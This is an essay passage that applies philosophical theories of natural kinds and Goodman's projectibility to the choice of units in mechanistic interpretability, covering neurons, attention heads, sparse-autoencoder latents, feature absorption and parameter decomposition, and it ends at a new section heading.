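# Natural-Kind Criteria for Units of Computation in Trained Neural Networks

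## Why a trained network does not come divided into units

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers reverse-engineer a network by breaking it into parts, proposing a role for each part, and testing the proposal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reports broad agreement that finding the right parts remains a central problem. Researchers have proposed neurons, attention heads, directions, circuits and pieces of weight matrices, and each choice divides the same network differently.

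Philosophers of science have long faced a version of this difficulty. Chemists sort matter into elements, biologists sort organisms into species and psychiatrists sort patients by diagnosis, and in each case one can ask whether the groups reflect the world or only the convenience of the people sorting. Philosophers call groups that reflect the world natural kinds, and they have proposed tests for identifying them. Little published work applies those tests to neural networks. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) come close in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, where they object that the field often assumes, without argument, that a network has one true decomposition. "Unit" is the neutral word for whatever a decomposition yields, meaning a set of a network's parts or computations that someone treats as one thing in an explanation.

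### What a network contains

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which are arranged in matrices (rectangular tables). The network takes an input, such as a picture or a stretch of text, encoded as a list of numbers. It multiplies this list by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next matrix. Each such stage is a layer, and the lists of numbers passed between layers are activations. Activations change with the input, but the weights stay fixed once training ends. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs come close to their targets, and no engineer assigns a job to any particular weight.

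A neuron is one hidden element of a layer. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to that sum to produce a single output number. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Most language models are transformers. Some of a transformer's layers consist of neurons, and others consist of attention heads, which move information from one token (a word or a fragment of one) to another. The transformer holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the path of these vectors through the network as a "residual stream". Every layer adds its output to a running sum, and later layers take their input from that sum.

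An attention head has four weight matrices. The query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K determine how strongly each token draws on the others. This attention pattern is A = softmax(xᵀ·W_Qᵀ·W_K·x), where softmax rescales a row of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O determine what information the head moves, and its output at token i is W_O·Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ·W_V·xⱼ. Different matrices therefore determine where a head takes information from and what it moves. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and the layer sums their outputs.

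### One computation in two sets of coordinates

If a hidden layer has two elements, an activation such as (3, 1) is a point in a plane. Any two directions that do not lie along one line can be used to locate that point, and such a pair is called a basis. Reading the activation as two facts, one about each element, uses the basis (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the basis (1, 1) and (1, −1), the same point has coordinates (2, 1), because (3, 1) = 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1).

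The choice of basis affects which activations look simple. The activation (2, 2) has two nonzero coordinates in the original basis but one in the new basis, where it becomes (2, 0). The reverse holds for (4, 0), which becomes (2, 2).

One might hope that the weights settle the matter, because they determine what happens to the activation next. In a purely linear network they do not. Let W1 be the matrix that produces the hidden activation and W2 the matrix that follows it. Let M be any invertible matrix, meaning one whose effect another matrix, M⁻¹, undoes. Then

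W2·W1 = (W2·M⁻¹)·(M·W1)

because M⁻¹ and M cancel in the middle. In their survey of such cases, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, call this a symmetry: a change to the weights that leaves the network's function as it was.

For example, let W1 have the rows (1, 2) and (1, 0), and let W2 be the single row (1, 2). The input (1, 1) gives the hidden activation (3, 1) and the output 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. Let M be the matrix that converts to the second basis, with rows (½, ½) and (½, −½). Then M·W1 has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and W2·M⁻¹ is the row (3, −1). The same input gives the hidden activation (2, 1) and the output 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. Both networks compute 3x₁ + 2x₂ for every input, but an experimenter who used ablation, which means switching off or replacing a part to see what changes, would reach opposite conclusions about their parts. Setting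 the second hidden number to zero lowers the first network's output from 5 to 3 and raises the second's from 5 to 6.

A nonlinearity that acts on each hidden number separately removes most of this freedom. With a ReLU between the two matrices, the outputs for the input (1, 1) stay the same because all the hidden numbers are positive. For the input (1, −1), both linear networks gave 1. With the ReLU, the first network's hidden activation (−1, 1) becomes (0, 1), and its output is 2. The second network's hidden activation (0, −1) becomes (0, 0), and its output is 0. The networks now compute different functions because the ReLU sets negative values to zero along particular axes, and the two networks have different axes.

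A nonlinearity still leaves some freedom to change a network's weights without changing the function it computes. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) proves a lemma, which it credits to Godfrey and colleagues, that if invertible matrices A and B satisfy ReLU(A·x) = B·ReLU(x) for every x, then A and B are the same matrix, and that matrix can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. With tanh, an S-shaped function symmetric about zero, one can reorder neurons and flip their signs. Zhao and colleagues report that, under known conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function have the same weights, apart from the order and signs of their neurons. ReLU networks can have further, hidden symmetries. Reordering and rescaling do not affect the question of units, because they change a neuron's label or its scale of measurement but leave the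 set of neurons the same.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say that a layer has a privileged basis when something in the architecture, such as a nonlinearity, makes certain directions special. They reserve the word "neuron" for those directions. Much of a transformer has no privileged basis. Setting aside a rescaling step, the layers' connections to the residual stream are linear, so one could rotate the whole stream and every matrix that touches it without changing what the model computes. The numbers inside a single head have a similar freedom. Zhao and colleagues show that a matching change to the key matrix cancels any invertible change to the query matrix, so one entry of a key vector means little by itself. Whole heads have less of this freedom. One can renumber them but cannot in general blend them, because softmax applies within each head separately.

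The architecture therefore marks out some parts, but those parts are not necessarily good units of explanation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues treat a privileged basis as the minimum condition for sensibly asking whether a neuron means anything. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues find the same problem in attention heads, and they cite evidence that some representations are spread across several layers.

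### Features, latents, circuits and subcomponents

The other candidates all depart from the architecture's own parts. The most familiar is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. Defining the term more tightly has proved hard. Elhage, Hume and colleagues consider three definitions:

- Any function of the input could count as a feature. This lets in too much, because "cat plus car" would then be as good a feature as "cat".
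- Features could be the properties that people can understand. This shuts out whatever a network has found and people have not yet grasped, such as some unknown chemical regularity in a model that predicts protein structure.
- A feature could be a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote the paper with this definition in mind, though they admit that it is slightly circular.

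Other papers also differ in how they use "feature". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent), and leave open whether it means anything. Williams and colleagues point out that writers use "feature" both for an internal part of the model and for what that part represents in the input, which philosophers distinguish as the vehicle and the content of a representation.

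Features need not correspond to individual neurons, because a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Two dimensions have only two axes, so no change of basis can give each of the five features its own axis.

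Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for directions of this kind. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which they train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Let x be an activation with n numbers. An encoder converts it into a longer list of m numbers, and a decoder turns that list back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

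f(x) = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f(x) + b_dec

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses this form. W_enc has m rows and n columns, W_dec has n rows and m columns, b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets, and σ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU. Each of the m entries of f(x) is a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. A latent is active on an input when its value is above zero. Dictionaries can be very large. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses eight dictionaries for a single layer of the language model GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents.

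Training minimises a loss with two terms, which *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives in its common version:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the sizes of all the latents, multiplied by λ, which the researcher picks. A larger λ leads to fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

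The second term breaks ties like the one in the two-dimensional example. Suppose a dictionary holds three directions of length one: (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). The activation (2, 2) can be written as 2 of the first plus 2 of the second, at a penalty of 4λ, or as about 2.83 of the diagonal, at a penalty of 2.83λ. Both rebuild the activation, but the loss is lower for the diagonal. This result depends on the penalty and the size of the dictionary, both of which the researcher chooses, and researchers dispute whether the latents are unique in any interesting sense. Sharkey and colleagues note that many writers call a dictionary entry a "latent" because "feature" has come to mean several things. A latent may or may not match a feature of the network.

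A circuit is a connected set of network parts, such as neurons, attention heads or latents, that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), for instance, treats circuits as groups of attention heads that can be found by tracing how information flows from layer to layer. The usual evidence for a circuit is ablation. Joshi and colleagues caution that if ablating a circuit changes the model's behaviour on the tested prompts, this shows that the circuit affects that behaviour, but not that the behaviour is located only there.

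The last candidate is a piece of the weights themselves. In Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues' *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) the starting point is that a network's parameters form one long vector with no obvious division into parts. The method cuts each weight matrix W into a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ U₁·V₁ᵀ + U₂·V₂ᵀ + … + U_C·V_Cᵀ

Each term is a parameter subcomponent. It measures how much of the direction V is present in the incoming activation and adds that amount of the direction U to the outgoing activation. The terms may outnumber the matrix's rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

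A matrix can be written as many such sums. The W1 of the earlier example is (1, 0)ᵀ·(1, 2) + (0, 1)ᵀ·(1, 0), which splits it by rows, and it is equally (1, 1)ᵀ·(1, 0) + (1, 0)ᵀ·(0, 2), which splits it by columns. Choosing between them requires a further criterion. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) proposed that as few subcomponents as possible should be causally important on any given input. A subcomponent is unimportant on an input to the extent that one can ablate it, wholly or in part and together with other unimportant ones, without changing the output. The 2026 method makes the test harsher by searching for the combination of ablations that does the most damage. When it was applied to a language model with 67 million parameters, the subcomponents it found in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. If those subcomponents are the better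 units, then the head, one of the few parts that the architecture does mark out, is the wrong unit. The researchers note in a footnote that one must first accept that a realistic network has true mechanisms at all.

### Joints and kinds

Sharkey and colleagues describe their aim as carving a network "at its joints". The image comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates praises dividing things into classes "where the natural joints are" rather than breaking the parts as a bad carver does. Philosophers have since used it to express the idea that some classifications are right because of how the world is.

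A natural kind is a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world, and not the interests and actions of human beings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* contrasts gold with "footwear under $100". If a sample is gold, one can infer that it will dissolve in mercury and resist most acids, while the price of a pair of shoes lets one infer something about a shopper's budget. Sharing a property is not enough to make things a kind. John Stuart Mill observed in the nineteenth century that white things do not form a kind, since little else follows from being white.

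Units in a neural network could form a natural kind even though people build the network, because the word "natural" applies to the grouping and not to the things in it. Vitamin C from a factory belongs to the same kind as vitamin C from an orange. The Stanford Encyclopedia leaves open whether a kind can be natural if all its members are artificial, and that question would apply to any kind of unit that occurred only in trained networks.

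The strictest account of kinds is essentialism, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam revived in the 1970s. An essence is a property, or set of properties, that all members of a kind have and nothing else has. Chemists discovered that the essence of gold is the atomic number 79, and anything with that number is gold however it looks. Species and psychiatric conditions seem to have no such property, so many later philosophers have proposed looser accounts. Richard Boyd argues that a kind can be a cluster of properties that tend to occur together, and John Dupré argues that there are many equally legitimate classifications that cut across one another. Conventionalists deny that nature itself is divided into kinds.

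### Where a unit ends, and when two units are the same

Theories of natural kinds usually start from things that are already separate. A chemist has samples and a zoologist has animals, and philosophers dispute how to group them. An interpretability researcher has a few billion weights and must first decide what the units are. This raises two questions, which have no standard names in either literature. The boundary question is which parts belong to a particular unit. The sameness question is when two units, in one network or in two, are of the same kind. Most theories of natural kinds address the sameness question. Interpretability needs an answer to both, since a claim such as "this circuit also occurs in that other model" presupposes that someone has decided which parts belong to the circuit. Plato's passage also touches on both questions, since Socrates mentions the joints and then the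 left and right halves of the body, whose parts share the same names.

Suppose that a layer contains two attention heads with identical weights. The sameness question is easy here, because no criterion could put exact copies into different kinds. The boundary question of whether they are one unit or two is harder. Since the outputs of heads add, a single head with its output matrix doubled could replace both without changing the network's function. The function would also stay the same if one head had 1.5 times the original output matrix and the other 0.5 times, or 3 times and −1 times. So although the architecture has two heads, there is reason to count them as one unit of computation.

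This also happens in trained networks, where the cases are less artificial. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers that learned tasks whose correct computation the researchers could specify in advance as a set of independent updates. The updates determined only the heads' combined contribution. Some heads specialised in one update, some combined with others to carry out a single update, and some contributed to several. A head could look meaningless when examined alone, even though the group implemented a precise computation.

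The opposite difficulty arises when the boundaries between components are clear but it is unclear how to group them. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) counts 25 heads in one language model, Pythia-1.4b, that show the attention pattern typical of induction heads. The architecture separates these heads cleanly, but it is unclear whether they all belong to one kind. Two heads can attend to the same token and still add quite different vectors to the residual stream, because W_V and W_O are independent of W_Q and W_K. If some of the 25 also share their work as the two copies do, the number of members depends on where one draws the boundaries, and the number of units may differ from the number of heads.

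## Projectibility as a test of a unit

A researcher who has studied five of the 25 induction heads in Pythia-1.4b can safely generalize to the other 20 only if "induction head" is a projectible category, meaning one whose observed members support reliable predictions about unobserved ones. Gold is projectible because tests on some samples reliably predict how others will behave in mercury. Many philosophers treat projectibility as the main sign of a natural kind. The idea comes from Nelson Goodman, who showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that a category can fit every observation so far and still be the wrong one to use for prediction.

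### Green and grue

Goodman challenged the simple view that instances of a generalisation count as evidence for it. *Goodman’s new riddle of induction*, a set of teaching notes, illustrates this view with the argument that, since each of 1,000 emeralds is green, all emeralds are green. The argument seems good because each premise is an instance of the conclusion.

Goodman then invented a word. An object is "grue" if someone examined it before a certain time t and it is green, or if nobody examined it before t and it is blue. Nothing changes colour at t. Suppose that t is midnight tonight:

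1. All 1,000 emeralds examined so far are green.
2. People examined all of them before midnight, so all of them are also grue.
3. If instances support a generalisation, the same emeralds support "all emeralds are grue".
4. An emerald that a miner first digs up tomorrow can be grue only if it is blue.
5. The 1,000 observations therefore support the prediction that tomorrow's emerald will be green and, equally well, the prediction that it will be blue.

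One can define a similar word for any colour, so on the simple view the same evidence supports any prediction. David Hume asked in the eighteenth century why the future should resemble the past. Goodman's puzzle remains even if it does, because one still has to know in which respects the two are alike.

Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed as artificial just because its definition mentions a time. He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so for that speaker the definition of "green" would mention a time.

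Goodman (1984) later wrote that a valid induction needs "right categorization" as well as the right formal relations between its sentences. A category is a way of sorting things, so it is neither true nor false. But an induction that uses a wrong category is invalid even if its conclusion is true.

### Entrenchment and similarity

Goodman's own solution relies on the history of language. People project a predicate when they use it to reason from observed cases to unobserved ones. The more often they have projected it, or another predicate true of the same things, the better entrenched it is. When two hypotheses fit all the observations but conflict about unobserved cases, Goodman prefers the one with the better entrenched predicates. He therefore prefers "green," which has a long record of use in predictions, to "grue," which has none.

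The obvious worry about entrenchment is that it makes good reasoning a matter of verbal habit. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965) argues that entrenchment does not adequately solve the riddle. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, remarks that philosophers have paid entrenchment surprisingly little attention, although the riddle is famous.

W. V. Quine offered a different answer in "Natural Kinds" (1969). He held that projectible predicates are those true of all and only the members of a kind, and that kinds rest on similarity. Two green emeralds are more alike than two grue ones of which only one is green. People are born with a rough sense of similarity, and Quine thought natural selection explained why it works, since creatures that generalised badly tended to die before they reproduced. Science later corrects this sense. For example, a marsupial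 mouse looks like an ordinary mouse, but biology classes it closer to a kangaroo.

Quine added that the things outside a kind need not form a kind themselves. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", and a green leaf is an instance of the second sentence. Yet people don't treat green leaves as evidence that ravens are black. Quine's explanation is that "non-black thing" and "non-raven" are not projectible.

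Neither answer applies easily to the inside of a network. Goodman relies on the habits of people who speak human languages, and Quine relies on a sense of similarity that evolved in animals that had to find food. There is no particular reason to expect training to make a network sort its inputs by either standard.

### A procedure for networks

Goodman and Quine did not write about neural networks, but their problem arises whenever someone labels a unit. A researcher who reads the passages on which a neuron fires most strongly, and then writes "fires on the names of months", has reasoned from a few dozen cases to all of them. The edge of the sample plays the part of t. Any other label that agrees with this one inside the sample and differs outside it stands to it as "grue" stands to "green". The researcher has one advantage over Goodman's emerald collector, though, which is that the network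 will run on new inputs at any time. One can therefore test a category instead of judging it in advance:

1. Record when the unit fires on a sample of text, and write a label from that sample alone.
2. Write a rival label that fits the same sample but has different consequences elsewhere.
3. Use each label to predict on which new passages from the same source the unit will fire.
4. Do the same with text from a different source.
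5. Use each label to predict how the output will change when one ablates the unit on those passages.
6. Compare the two labels' scores with each other.

In an invented example, a unit fires on 40 words in a sample of British news reports, all of them names of months. One researcher labels it "month names". Another notices that the reports always write dates in the form "14 March", and proposes "month names that follow a number". The two labels fit the sample equally well.

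| Text (invented figures) | Month names | Those after a number | Unit fires on | Correct predictions of firing from "month names" | Correct predictions of firing from "month names after a number" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original news sample | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| New reports, same source | 50 | 48 | 48 | 48 of 50 | 48 of 48 |
| Novels | 100 | 20 | 21 | 21 of 100 | 20 of 20, with one firing missed |

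Testing on new text from the same source barely distinguishes the labels, because news reports seldom contain cases where the labels disagree. Novels contain many sentences like "they married in April", and the first label fails on these.

Suppose the ablation then shows that switching off the unit lowers the model's probability for a year as the next word from 0.50 to 0.30 on the 20 passages from novels with a numbered date, but hardly changes the output on the one stray firing. The second label would look even better, since its only miss was a firing that had little effect on the output.

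### Female names except Lily

Sparse autoencoders provide real examples of "grue"-like categories. One example comes from dictionaries of several sizes for one layer of a small language model trained on simple children's stories. The 300-latent dictionary has a latent that fires on female names and on words such as "she", "her" and "girl". The 1,000-latent dictionary has one that looks almost identical, except that it often does not fire on "Lily" and "Sue". Other latents fire on those names instead, one on "Sue" and one on "Lily" and a few similar names.

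Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this phenomenon feature absorption. A latent seems to follow a general rule but fails to activate in some cases the rule covers, where more specific latents activate instead. In feature splitting, by contrast, a larger dictionary divides one latent into several narrower ones that are each easy to describe.

Anyone who labelled the silent-on-Lily latent from a sample without the name Lily would write "female names". Entrenchment favours this label because people have always made predictions about female names, but never about "female names except Lily". Quine's similarity also favours it, since Lily resembles Anna in every way that matters to English speakers. Both criteria would therefore lead to the false prediction that the latent activates on Lily.

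The holes appear because they lower the sparsity penalty in the training loss. Suppose the network represents "female name" and "Lily" by orthogonal unit vectors p and c, and its activation on the word "Lily" is p + c. Two separate latents reconstruct this activation with a penalty of 2λ, while a single "Lily" latent pointing along p + c reconstructs it with a penalty of about 1.41λ, just as the diagonal gave a lower penalty for (2, 2) in the earlier example. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the loss is lower when the general "female name" latent is inactive on "Lily".

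The latent for "Lily" can include the direction p for "female name" only because every Lily is female. If "Lily" often occurred without "female name", the merged latent would add p where it did not belong and make the reconstruction less accurate. Chanin and colleagues showed the effect in a toy model with four known features in a space of 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, a sparse autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. The researchers then made one feature occur only when another was present. The latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific latent's direction became the sum of the two features' directions. The autoencoder recovered the other two features as well as before.

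Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version in *C2R*. If the two parts of an activation have strengths z₁ and z₂, two separate latents incur a penalty of z₁ + z₂, while a merged one incurs √(z₁² + z₂²), which is always smaller. Sparse autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest latents on each input, instead of using a penalty, have the same bias because merging uses one place instead of two and frees the other for another latent.

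In a real language model, nobody knows the true features in advance, so Chanin and colleagues studied a property that anyone can check, the first letter of a word. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma-2-2B and a large public set of sparse autoencoders for it. For comparison, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a layer's activations. One latent, number 6510, seemed to stand for "starts with S". It scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that combines false alarms and misses. But it did not fire on "short", although the probe detected the S there and the model could spell the word.

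The latent that fired was number 1085, which responds to "short" in its various spellings. Its direction contains about a fifth as much of the S direction as latent 6510's does, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Ablating it damaged the model's answer about the first letter far more than ablating any other latent did. Removing the S direction from latent 1085 before ablating it eliminated this large effect.

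The network therefore groups words differently from latent 6510. The network uses the same S direction to spell "short" as it does for other S-words, but the latent fires on a narrower class that excludes "short" for no reason related to spelling. Testing only where the latent fires would have shown only that the label "starts with S" was sometimes wrong. The ablation showed that the label fits the direction but not the latent.

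Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the several hundred language-model sparse autoencoders they tested. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, describes the typical result as a latent that fires on 95% of the words beginning with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. Absorption can also be partial, with the general latent still firing but weakly, so checking only whether a latent is on or off will miss some of it.

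A defender of the latents could use the whole dictionary to predict the exceptions. Seeing that "Lily" has its own latent, they could write the label "female names that have no latent of their own". That label may well project to new text, but it describes how one dictionary assigns words to latents, and a different dictionary for the same network will have different exceptions. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, reduced absorption by training nested dictionaries, in which the first few latents must also reconstruct the activations on their own. Their reconstructions were slightly worse. In the children's-story model, a nested dictionary with 25,000 latents has one whose activations correlate at 0.98 with the original female-words latent. The closest match in an ordinary dictionary of that size fires only on forms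 of "she".

A reliable statistical link between units can also mislead. Researchers often treat one latent as a more specific version of another if the second fires whenever the first does. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat et al., 2026) found that this rule pairs unrelated latents. One latent in the paper fires mostly on expressions of time such as "today" and "morning", but it is also faintly active on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The rule therefore counted a latent for those political words as a special case of the time latent. The political latent perfectly predicts that the time latent is active, but the link supports almost no other predictions, just as knowing that a thing is white, in Mill's example, tells us almost nothing else about it.

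### Describing the neurons of a large model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious recent test of this sort. It studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available language model. The study, by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, accompanies Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The model is a mixture of experts, which means its neurons come in groups called experts and a router picks some of the groups for each token. A shared expert runs on every token.

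Tigges and colleagues tested whether a neuron's weak activations matter. This bears on whether the neuron is projectible, because if they did matter, a label for its strong firings would leave out much of what it does. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero for each token, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme values, above the 97th percentile or, for negative activations, below the 3rd.

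The study also examined how many different jobs a neuron has. It traced which earlier parts of the network drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, then grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others, but some had several unrelated jobs.

The last question was whether a short description of a neuron allows predictions. Here they used AI agents, which ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it in ordinary language. Other models then worked from the description alone:

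- A judge model decided whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's activation token by token where the neuron fires strongly. Substituting these values for the real ones repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be repaired at all.
- A model wrote new text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

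The 73% figure is a share of the damage that the best possible substitute could repair. For example, with invented numbers, if ablating a neuron did 100 units of damage and the best possible substitute could repair 80, a score of 73% would mean that the simulation repaired about 58. The test is still demanding, because a simulation with the right topic but the wrong timing or strength would repair much less. It also covers the ablation step, which most work on labels leaves out.

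Another good test of a neuron's description is to write new text that fits it and check whether the neuron activates. Because the text comes from the description and not from the sample behind it, a description that merely happened to fit the sample should fail. This does not test whether the neuron stays inactive on everything the description excludes.

The sparsity figure depends on which neurons are counted. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) explains that Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest of 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and left the shared expert untouched. When the shared expert is counted too, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the 2.9% rise. So the result holds, but the share of neurons kept is larger than 7.8%.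 The group also measured 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

### Whether random text is a hard enough comparison

Of the three, the 95% figure most resembles a test of projectibility, but it is the weakest evidence. Random passages are seldom similar to the passages on which a given neuron fires, so a vague or partly wrong description can still tell them apart.

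For example, suppose a test of the invented month unit uses 50 passages on which the unit fires and 50 random passages, one of which mentions a month with no number before it. A judge with the label "month names" gets 99 of the 100 right, and a judge with the correct label gets all 100. If the test instead replaces the random passages with 50 that contain a month and no number before it, the judge with the wrong label predicts that the unit fires on all of them and scores 50 out of 100, which is no better than guessing. The judge with the correct label still scores 100.

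Quine argued that a green leaf does not confirm "all ravens are black", even though it is neither black nor a raven. Similarly, a random passage that does not activate the neuron agrees with the neuron's label but does not really test it. The useful passages fit either the label or a close rival label, but not both. They are harder to collect than random ones because someone has to think of the rival first.

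A unit's score should also be compared with the score a meaningless unit would get. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named their paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues point out that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, produce plausible explanations for networks whose weights are still random. They want researchers to test each finding against explicit rival hypotheses about the computation. Joshi and colleagues likewise warn that automatic descriptions can score highly on random structure. Tigges and colleagues did include random directions as a baseline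 when they examined the neurons' roles, but the 95% figure comes from a comparison with random text.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) makes tougher comparisons, using neurons in openly available models to detect harmful text. Shone and Dunlap chose the neurons based on the passages that activate them, their automatic descriptions and their effect on the output, without any labelled examples of harm. The neurons generally beat keyword search and a search for similar passages, but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The same kind of neuron steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. A description that supports both uses has passed a harder test than telling relevant text from random text, though the margin over the simpler tools is the most important figure.

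### Labels that change with the text

The text sample researchers use to label a unit can mislead them even if they test the label strictly. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) reported that a BERT neuron's strongest activations could suggest one simple concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another. Any one collection covers only a small part of possible English. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists this result among the reasons researchers gave up on neurons.

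The objection returned four days after the Goodfire study appeared. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that the choice of prompts and documents is of "paramount importance", because people want to understand models in order to foresee what they will do in new situations. The post suggests several harder sources of text:

- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as a randomly generated decision problem
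- strings of random words
- the rare tokens that are known to make models behave oddly
- system prompts and other documents that get special emphasis late in training
- malicious prompts, including attempts to get round a model's safeguards

It also proposes that an explanation of a model's behaviour should be more informative than reading the prompt. In the procedure's terms, the prompt is a rival label that is available without analysing the model.

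The network itself can narrow the sample of tokens on which a neuron is judged. inneratom-ai found that neurons in the experts of a mixture-of-experts model look unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The group has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, and the result may not carry over. If it did, a neuron's label would be accurate only among tokens that the router had already selected.

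One response is to label a neuron by what it adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap study this as well as what makes the neuron fire. The added vector lies along the same line whatever the text. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds the word "John" both when the prompt is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two contexts have nothing obvious in common, and an automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. A researcher who labelled the neuron from texts about computer security would make poor predictions about texts on the Bible, but the label "adds John" covers both. In about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

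A label for a neuron's output doesn't predict the contexts in which the neuron will fire, and identifying those still requires a sample of text. A unit can therefore be projectible for one property and not for another, so a claim about projectibility should specify the property to be predicted.

### Rival divisions that all predict well

A label that passes every test, on new sources and against clever rivals, could still describe one of several incompatible ways to divide the network. The two small linear networks from the discussion of coordinates are an example. Both compute 3x₁ + 2x₂, but the first has the hidden numbers x₁ + 2x₂ and x₁, and the second has x₁ + x₂ and x₂. Each formula, used as a label, predicts its hidden number exactly on every possible input. The ablations are just as predictable, since setting the second hidden number to zero always changes the output by −2x₁ in the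 first network and by +x₂ in the second. Both divisions therefore pass a test of projectibility perfectly.

Nonlinear networks leave less freedom in choosing units, but researchers face a similar choice in practice. The research group Transluce showed in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be as sparse and as faithful to a model's behaviour as circuits built from the latents of sparse autoencoders. Neurons and latents divide the same layer in different ways, so good predictions from one division are not a reason to reject the other.

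Joshi and colleagues use the idea of equivalence classes, sets of hypotheses that the available tests cannot tell apart. They compare such hypotheses to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look, weigh and feel the same. Only a magnet separates them, and more tests of look, weight or feel would not help. On this view, a label that predicts firing on new text is evidence of an association, and showing that the unit causes anything requires interventions such as ablation. Even with interventions, several ways of dividing the network may remain possible, as with the linear networks.

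Projectibility also does little to settle the boundary question. For the two attention heads with identical weights, any label that correctly predicts one head's contribution also predicts the pair's, so the predictions are the same whether a researcher counts one unit or two.

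## Units as clusters of properties with a common cause

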